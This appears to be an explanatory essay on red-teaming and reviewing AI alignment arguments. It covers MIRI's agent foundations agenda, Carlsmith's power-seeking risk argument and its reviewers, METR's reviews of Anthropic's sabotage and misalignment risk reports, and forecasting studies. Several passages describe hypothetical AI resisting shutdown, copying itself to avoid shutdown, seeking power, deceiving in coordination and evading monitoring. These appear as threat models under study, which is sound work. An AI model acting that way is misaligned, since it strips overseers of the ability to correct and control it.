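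Soares accepted many of the criticisms. When a reviewer said that *Asymptotic Convergence* added very little to existing knowledge, he called it a good review and agreed with nearly all of it. But he defended the work against the complaint that an algorithm was far too slow to use, replying that the existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so an exponential-time method was progress. When an adviser objected that real AI would rely on rules of thumb and not proofs, he answered that rules of thumb which approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either.

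### Dewey's assessment

In his 2017 account, Dewey set out the version of MIRI's case that he found most convincing:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the AI catastrophically misaligned.

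Dewey's summary concluded that the best way to avoid catastrophe is to start by understanding what reasoning is. Soares called the summary decent but reworded its third step. He expected serious flaws mostly to produce systems that didn't work or were obviously misaligned, but he worried that small early choices could make a system extremely hard to align later, much as a minor decision about text in the C programming language in the early 1970s still causes security holes. By this point Dewey could restate the case in a form that Soares nearly accepted, so Dewey's disagreement was close to a reasoned rejection.

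His main objection was that he knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. The best-known such description is AIXI, which defines an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told him only that they found it inspiring. Soares thought AIXI was a poor example because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with the foundations laid by Turing, Shannon and Bayes.

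Dewey gave three probabilities, all of them rough:

- About 25 percent that the agenda's descriptions would apply to advanced AI systems.
- About 20 percent that the research, once mature, would significantly help people to build aligned AI, supposing that they had done little other alignment research.
- About 10 percent that it would significantly help once other alignment research was taken into account. He used this figure to think about funding.

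The last figure is lower because he saw a more promising approach, which was to train AI directly to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. He was about 75 percent confident that other research, especially this approach, looked better than MIRI's. But he didn't think a 10 percent chance was too small to fund. Few others would pay for the work, and he thought it was wrong to assign a very low probability, such as 1 percent, to MIRI being closer to the truth than he was.

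He also based his judgment partly on who else believed in the agenda. If it were very promising, he would have expected more AI researchers to champion it, including those who had thought carefully about AI risk. He admitted he didn't know how many advocates would change his mind.

MIRI wrote in an unusual style and had few academic ties, so some of the lack of interest was surely due to poor communication. Dewey thought this wasn't the whole explanation, for three reasons. The reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. He had talked at length with the technical advisers and believed their views came from knowledge and research taste. And AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed. Some were working on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction, and Stuart Russell had made the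 alignment problem a central theme of his work.

The first reason is the weakest, because an adviser could describe the *Asymptotic Convergence* paper well and still have to guess why MIRI cared about it. The reception of corrigibility is better evidence, since the same people had proposed it in much the same style. But it is much easier to explain why an AI should accept correction than why anyone should want probabilities for unproved theorems.

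Dewey raised a counterexample himself. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a real advance, mostly because he had talked with a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, and partly because he knew of no good objections to it. Yet few professional philosophers advocated it, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. The same could in principle be true of the work on logical uncertainty, but he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied that work closely and admired it.

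### One favourable review

Later in 2017 he had one such expert, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer but described them as someone interested in AI safety whom the machine-learning community generally regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. The critic lost his bet, and the winner had the $1,000 sent to MIRI.

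Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't normally make such a grant based on one review. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had made several other grants in AI safety. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

The favourable review suggests that the 2016 process underrated MIRI's technical ability, because it judged the two logical uncertainty papers separately, although their value lay in the work they led to. The review is much weaker evidence for the foundational answers, because a machine-learning researcher can recognise an excellent theorem about reasoning without knowing whether anyone can use it to align an AI. Open Philanthropy also had a reason to keep looking for an enthusiast, and a funder who asks enough excellent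 researchers will eventually find one who likes almost any serious piece of work.

### The agenda since then

By 2017, MIRI had begun to move its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. In 2024 it made policy and communications its priority and, according to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), parted ways with the Agent Foundations team. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group. In the discussion of the newsletter, a staff member said the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member was glad the research existed. Demski, who co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Some former team members applied for funding through a new network called AFFINE but received relatively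 little.

MIRI's loss of hope doesn't show that the agenda's concepts were wrong, because a group may give up on a sound theory it no longer expects to finish in time. That would still be a failure of the agenda's answer about how it would help, as with short timelines in a pre-mortem.

The people involved still disagree about what the research achieved. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Influencing how researchers talk is an achievement, but it isn't what MIRI promised when it made the case for the research.

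Others are still trying to explain the agenda. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, suggests that many people don't "get" the field because it is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its researchers want to understand something in the real world, but they work almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. Altair can't see how an experiment would help, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and he doesn't think today's models behave like them. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without running experiments.

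A long reply to Altair argues that without experiments, researchers can't tell which of many elegant theories describes anything real. The critic says they could test their ideas on humans and current AI models, both of which behave like agents to some degree. The critic also suspects that computation was unusually easy to capture in mathematics, and that agency may not be. Another reader pointed out that relativity and information theory also came from thinking from first principles. Even so, Altair doesn't give the fourth foundational answer. If evidence from people and current AI can't count against a theory of agents, it is hard to say what would show the theory was wrong before somebody relied on it.

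In 2026 a former DeepMind researcher called agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding, and the only one he considered reliably good to promote. He also said a logic professor had told him that a 2013 paper on truth and probability by Christiano and others belonged in every logic textbook. An early contributor to the field disagreed about its usefulness. He thought it had little connection to the AI that companies were now building, and was "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

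Events since 2016 count against one of the two claims Soares identified that year. He thought basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first, but today's most capable systems use deep learning, and their developers understand little of how those systems reason. Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected the agenda to be least useful in this situation. MIRI might answer that hardly anyone funded the alternative. Nobody has yet settled Soares's other claim, that aligning a smarter-than-human system will be extremely hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

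## Commissioning a red-team review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers how good MIRI's research was. Red-team reviewers have the less neutral task of finding what is wrong with a plan or an argument. Whoever commissions a red-team review has to choose the critics, decide how to pay them and what to show them, and agree beforehand on who can publish what.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

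The easiest critic to find is a colleague who agrees to argue the other side. The Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to oppose each proposed saint, and many organisations have borrowed the idea. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared appointed critics with people who really disagree.

Spirituality & Health (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation claim with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written beforehand. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low payment. In some groups, the third person wanted a high one. Some participants in these groups believed this person was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The person's arguments were the same either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case,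 and those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held.

In one study, critics given the role of devil's advocate had less effect than a real dissenter, even when they believed the objections. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree privately with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. The real dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending.

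Later work supports real disagreement but doesn't settle whether it works better than a devil's advocate. Psychologists have asked groups to choose among options such as job candidates when each member knows only some of the relevant facts. Groups whose members started with different favourites found the best candidate more often than groups that started in agreement, even if nobody's favourite was the best one. MacBride (2015) reports research by Lindred Greer of Stanford that favours a devil's advocate who points out a team's weaknesses so carefully that the others hardly notice a conflict. That research supports tactful criticism, which a sincere critic could also offer.

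Nemeth's experiments measured how much a critic stimulated other people's thinking. A red team also produces its own list of faults, and someone who doesn't object to goal reading can still find an error in the experiments behind the third premise, that goal records look much the same across tasks. Assigned critics are therefore useful for checking parts of an argument that nobody doubts. But the goal-reading team will probably think harder about whether agents keep goal records at all if the objection comes from someone who believes they don't.

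The reviewer may run a rival agenda and so have a stake in the result. The team can still commission the review, provided it tells readers about the rival agenda and gets another review from someone who doesn't run one.

### Six premises and twelve reviewers

The most thoroughly reviewed argument about AI risk is probably the one in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which asked people with very different views to review the draft. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

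1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, and that make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people (65 percent).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80 percent).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
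4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. Catastrophe: losing power in this way destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments, and Carlsmith added replies to some of them. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The table gives the reviewers' probabilities in percent, along with those of superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) who later rated the same premises.

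| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
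| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
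| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The reviewers' highest overall figure is nearly four million times their lowest. If they had given only overall figures, nobody could have told what they disagreed about. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44 percent, and Aschenbrenner's to about 0.5 percent. They nearly agree about incentives. They differ most about disempowerment, where Kokotajlo's figure is almost five times as high, and then about timelines, where it is three times as high. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI, unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception. Kokotajlo doubted that society would get suitable warnings or respond to them well. They could usefully argue about this rather than about incentives.

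Other pairs of reviewers disagreed about different premises. Wallace, a philosopher, thought understanding an AI's goals might be closely connected with knowing how to build such a system at all, and gave the timelines premise only 10 percent. Thorstad, also a philosopher, wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and gave the alignment difficulty premise 0.1 percent. The premises about incentives and catastrophe had the broadest support. Every reviewer who gave a figure put each at 50 percent or more, except Thorstad on incentives and the anonymous computer scientist on catastrophe. The reviews are several years old, and those who gave the timelines premise 10 to 30 percent might well give it more now.

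Several reviewers objected to the structure of the argument. Kokotajlo worried that multiplying a chain of premises gives too low an estimate, and his overall figure of 65 percent is well above the product of his six premise probabilities. Soares shared the worry and used only three figures: 85 percent for timelines, 95 percent for something like alignment difficulty, and 95 percent for catastrophe given those two. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but its estimate much too low. Lifland wanted an argument that starts from what has to go right, where multiplying would lower the estimated chance of a good outcome instead.

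Some of the disagreement was about what the premises meant. Garfinkel and Thorstad wanted a clearer account of planning, while Thorstad and Lifland asked what counted as "strategic awareness", the understanding of power in the first premise. One of the superforecasters later gave two sets of forecasts because the term could mean two things. The anonymous computer scientist gave the catastrophe premise a probability far below 0.1 percent, although the premise is only that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. The published table suggests that this reviewer may have misread it. If so, averaging the reviewers' answers would count a misunderstanding as a confident rejection.

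### What the superforecasters disputed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters to review the argument. They first worked alone, then used a platform where they could challenge one another. Some others also joined in. The table shows the medians of their last forecasts, from May 2023.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, a fifth of the author's original 5 percent, even though they gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than he did. Together, those premises come to 42 percent on their figures and 21 percent on his. Their lower estimate is due to the last three premises, which together come to 0.5 percent on their figures and 25 percent on his. They largely accepted that people would build such systems and have trouble aligning them, but they didn't expect the trouble to escalate.

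Their figures aren't entirely consistent, since the six medians multiply to 0.2 percent, not 1 percent. They also gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for the timelines premise. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they differ enough to explain the gap. On another question, they gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. That covers a much longer period, but the same people can sound more worried when asked a different question.

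Carlsmith lowered his confidence only slightly, because the written arguments hadn't moved him much, he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was, and he didn't know how far to trust forecasters on questions about the distant future. The last reason is fair, since superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. He was even less inclined to defer to them on the catastrophe premise, which is largely a question of ethics. But he conceded that if higher forecasts would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him at least somewhat less confident.

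### A missing step in an argument about ideal agents

A red team can also check the usual support for a single claim that many arguments depend on. Philosophers have done this for two claims that matter to agent foundations, although the researchers who relied on the claims did not commission the work.

One claim is that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. People who worry about AI risk have used this claim to argue that advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly, and so tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Yudkowsky and others supported the claim with what they called coherence theorems. They said these show that any other kind of agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning it does worse by its own standards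 than it could have. Somebody could exploit such an agent through a series of trades, so a very capable agent presumably wouldn't behave that way.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems and found none that proves an agent can be exploited unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. To link this result to exploitation, somebody has to show that an agent that breaks any of the conditions will follow dominated strategies.

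Thornley argued that this step fails for completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, and still can't when the Rome holiday costs £10 more. It might swap Rome for Oslo, then swap Oslo for the more expensive Rome holiday, and so pay £10 for the holiday it started with. The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Since it turned down the cheaper Rome holiday, it refuses the more expensive one. Nobody can exploit it this way, even though it still doesn't rank Rome against Oslo.

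Yudkowsky replied that an agent also does badly when it passes up free gains, even if nobody takes money from it. Thornley asked how the agent in his example had done that. John Wentworth and David Lorell made a similar argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. All the members could expect to do better if they agreed in advance to decide some trades by lot, and an agent that kept making such agreements would come to act as if its preferences were complete. Sami Petersen answered with a formal choice rule and proved that agents with incomplete preferences avoid dominated strategies if they follow it.

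Thornley's critique was a reasoned rejection. He stated the claim as its users had stated it, identified the condition under which the argument fails and gave an example of an agent that they could examine. Wentworth and Lorell replied with a new argument about what agents have an incentive to become, rather than saying that a theorem already proves the claim. Thornley didn't show that advanced AI won't maximise expected utility, since training might still produce agents that do. He has since proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown.

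### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Soares and Yudkowsky also proposed functional decision theory, an account of how an ideal agent should choose. Under this theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that other people may be running or predicting. If someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on that prediction, the agent should choose as though its choice also determined the prediction. Under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, an agent should consider only what its action will cause from now on.

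The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and in 2018 Schwarz explained his recommendation on his blog. In one of his examples, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a man's indiscretion. Refusing to pay would hurt both of them, and would hurt the man more than paying would. Functional decision theory can imply that he should refuse, because a blackmailer who could predict his refusal would never have approached him. Schwarz objected that the blackmailer has already approached him, so refusing now only makes things worse.

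In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might never have existed. So under the theory he should have children, even though his father decided long ago.

Defenders answer that Schwarz judges the theory only after things have gone wrong. A man known to refuse blackmail is seldom threatened, so he does better over his life than one who pays. They also call the second example unfair, because the father follows functional decision theory whichever theory the son follows. If each father had used his son's theory, a son who remained childless because he followed causal decision theory would probably never have been born.

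This was also mostly a reasoned rejection. Schwarz understood the theory well enough to work out its advice in new cases. Its defenders generally accept that it advises refusing the blackmailer, but they dispute whether that is a fault. The disagreement seems to be about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate a single act in the agent's actual situation or a way of choosing across all the situations the agent might face. More examples won't settle this, because each side will interpret them in its own way.

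Another of his objections fits the three results less well, because it concerns an unfinished answer, which a referee can't restate. To apply the theory, an agent has to work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output than it actually does, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledged that they had no general account of how to do this.

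One referee's opinion also doesn't settle how philosophers regard a theory. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most selective journals, published a paper in which Levinstein and Soares defended functional decision theory.

### Payment, access and publication

AI companies now invite outsiders to review their safety arguments, on terms that have varied. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of its report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could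 have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

In November METR used extensive access to private data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published the results. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR kept the right to tell readers that material had been redacted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

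The reviewers with greater access could therefore share less of the evidence that had persuaded them. Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Most alignment agendas have fewer commercial secrets. The goal-reading team, for example, could show reviewers every failed reading and let them publish the worst.

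Reviewers also need some independence from the people they review. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any access it grants. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has still published severe criticism of Anthropic, but readers can't tell whether friendships made any of it milder.

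Payment can have a similar effect, since a reviewer may hope for another commission. But paid reviewers don't always agree with the organization paying them. Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters to review its own employee's argument, and their estimate was well below his. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the verdict removes the most obvious temptation, and it helps if the money comes from a funder instead of the team. Paying for each error would encourage reviewers to list many small ones.

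Reviewers make mistakes too, so the authors should be able to correct facts and print replies next to the objections, as Carlsmith did, but not edit the reviewer's conclusions. If they revise the document in response, readers still need to see the review of the earlier version. METR (2026) did this in May for the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that covered the expected revisions, and recommended that people read the original. Otherwise the company's corrections would have hidden the faults the review had found.

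### Accepting a conclusion without its support

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The rating was "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the case in numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

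Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, which weakens the evidence that the risk is low.

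These positions are consistent because a catastrophe of this kind needs several things to go wrong at once. Suppose a model must have a harmful aim, be capable enough to carry it out, and get past the company's safeguards. In this invented example, the company and the reviewer agree that today's model has a 0.5 percent chance of being capable enough, but they disagree about everything else.

| | Company | Reviewer |
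|---|---|---|
| The model has a harmful aim | 2% | 30% |
| The safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk today, if capability is 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.075% |
| Risk from a later model, if capability is 20% | 0.04% | 3% |

The company and the reviewer would both call today's risk low. When a much more capable model arrives, the company can still call the risk low on the same evidence, but the reviewer can't. The company would be wrong to quote the reviewer's earlier agreement in support of its alignment training, which the reviewer never accepted.

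A reviewer can also accept a report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic's February report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the argument weak, in part because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported a case of the model doing so since its release.

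A reviewer can accept a report's conclusion about overall risk but dispute a finding that leads up to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A reviewer of an alignment agenda should give a separate verdict on each premise and state the evidence for that verdict. A reviewer might agree that goal reading deserves money because it is cheap and its researchers are good. Those are reasons to fund the team, but they don't support the premise that agents keep a record of their goals, so the team shouldn't count that agreement as a pass.

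### Signs of a poor review

A review that mainly objects to style has probably not tested the argument. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers wanted a simpler structure with less detail and precision, which Carlsmith could have accepted without changing any of his probabilities. The same reviewer also raised substantive objections, including that making AI more capable might require better control over its decisions. The complaints about the term "strategic awareness" were also substantive, though they may look stylistic, because one forecaster's answers depended on what the term meant.

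A poor reviewer also attacks a weak version of the argument when a stronger one is available. Building the strongest version before criticising it is often called steelmanning. After pointing out that exploitation doesn't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Thornley looked for the best argument that could fill the gap and explained why he thought it failed. If he had stopped earlier, a defender could have supplied that argument. A reviewer who objects to goal reading because networks have no desires is attacking a weak version, since the team needs only an internal record that affects the agent's plans, whether or not the agent wants anything.

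The last sign is that the document hasn't changed after the review. Authors may have good reasons for leaving it unchanged, as Carlsmith thought he did with the superforecasters, and he published his. A change can also be too vague to help. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report that his estimate had risen from about 5 percent to over 10, but he didn't say in it which premises he had become more confident about.

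Suppose a red team persuades the goal-reading researchers that overseers will often misread an accurate sentence about an agent's aim. The researchers should then lower their probability for the fourth premise, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.4, which reduces the product from 0.16 to 0.13. If they leave it at 0.5, they should record their reason next to the objection so that the next reviewer can start from there.

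## Setting up an adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, who choose the questions and tests together before anyone has seen a result. Each side finds it harder to dismiss a result it dislikes because it helped design the test. A red-team review, by contrast, can end with an objection from the critic and a reply from the authors without changing what either believes. The collaboration takes longer than a review and needs sceptics who are willing to sign a report alongside the authors.

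### How many bank tellers are like Linda?

Kahneman developed the procedure while studying errors of judgement. He and Amos Tversky had described to people an outspoken woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how well Linda fitted each description and ignoring the logic.

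The psychologist Ralph Hertwig attributed the error to the word "and", which can mean two groups combined or only their overlap. He expected the error to disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as combining groups. Kahneman accepted this wording but predicted that the error would remain. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the test, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each group of students estimated the number for only one description. The table shows the average answers.

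| Experiment | Proposed by | Bank tellers | Version with "and" | Version with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students also estimate one other occupation | Both | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. Students estimate nothing else | Hertwig | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Students first rank the description among five others | Kahneman | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" came true in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second, so the second and third experiments each supported the man who had proposed them. Kahneman called the second result a complete surprise. He suggested that people reason more carefully when they have nothing to compare a description with, and admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the data. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error. They still disagreed about what people do when they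 compare descriptions. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and, according to FORRT's replication atlas, found the error again in the Linda problem but no support for the explanation based on ambiguity.

Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into advice for other opponents:

- Both sides agree on a first study. Each says beforehand what result would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect.
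- An arbiter whom both sides trust records these predictions, settles disputes and controls the data. If one side walks out, the arbiter can publish with the other.
- Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side can then propose one more experiment.
- Everyone signs a single article, which states what they agree on. If they still disagree about something important, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance.
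- Everyone works to deadlines, because delays lead to quarrels.

They thought the method was new until Edwin Locke wrote to them. In an *Erratum* (2001), they apologised and credited Latham, Erez and Locke, who had used a similar procedure in 1988 to resolve a dispute about whether people should help set their own goals.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried the method on AI risk. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments.

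The institute therefore organised a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on the question. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

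| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

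An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The severe outcomes in the fifth row also included the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

The discussions account for only part of the concerned group's drop from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues later published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* in *Risk Analysis*.

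Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. When participants listed the other group's best arguments at the end, their lists closely resembled what that group had written. This is a weaker check than having authors correct a restatement sentence by sentence, and some participants still felt misunderstood. But people who have spent 80 hours on an argument and can summarise it have usually understood its main steps. The sceptics mainly objected that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, and learning more about AI wouldn't by itself settle how much trust such arguments deserve.

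Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, and they gave similar chances of something terrible happening within a thousand years. An alignment team could ask about several dates, because an outsider who says "this won't matter" may mean that it won't matter before 2050.

### Measuring how good a crux is

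The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising, and spent about an hour on each of four. Nearly all the questions were about events before 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Call the possible crux C and the catastrophe U. The formula is:

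VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero if the probability doesn't change. Because D uses logarithms, a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts as important even though the difference is tiny.

One of their examples is Alice, who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent. This also fixes what she must believe if it doesn't happen, since the two possibilities have to average out to her present 20 percent:

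(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

D is 0.00797 for the move from 20 to 28 percent and 0.00267 for the move from 20 to 15.7 percent. The value of information is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. The most informative possible question, one whose answer would let Alice know whether the catastrophe will happen, would score 0.217. Her crux scores about 2 percent of that.

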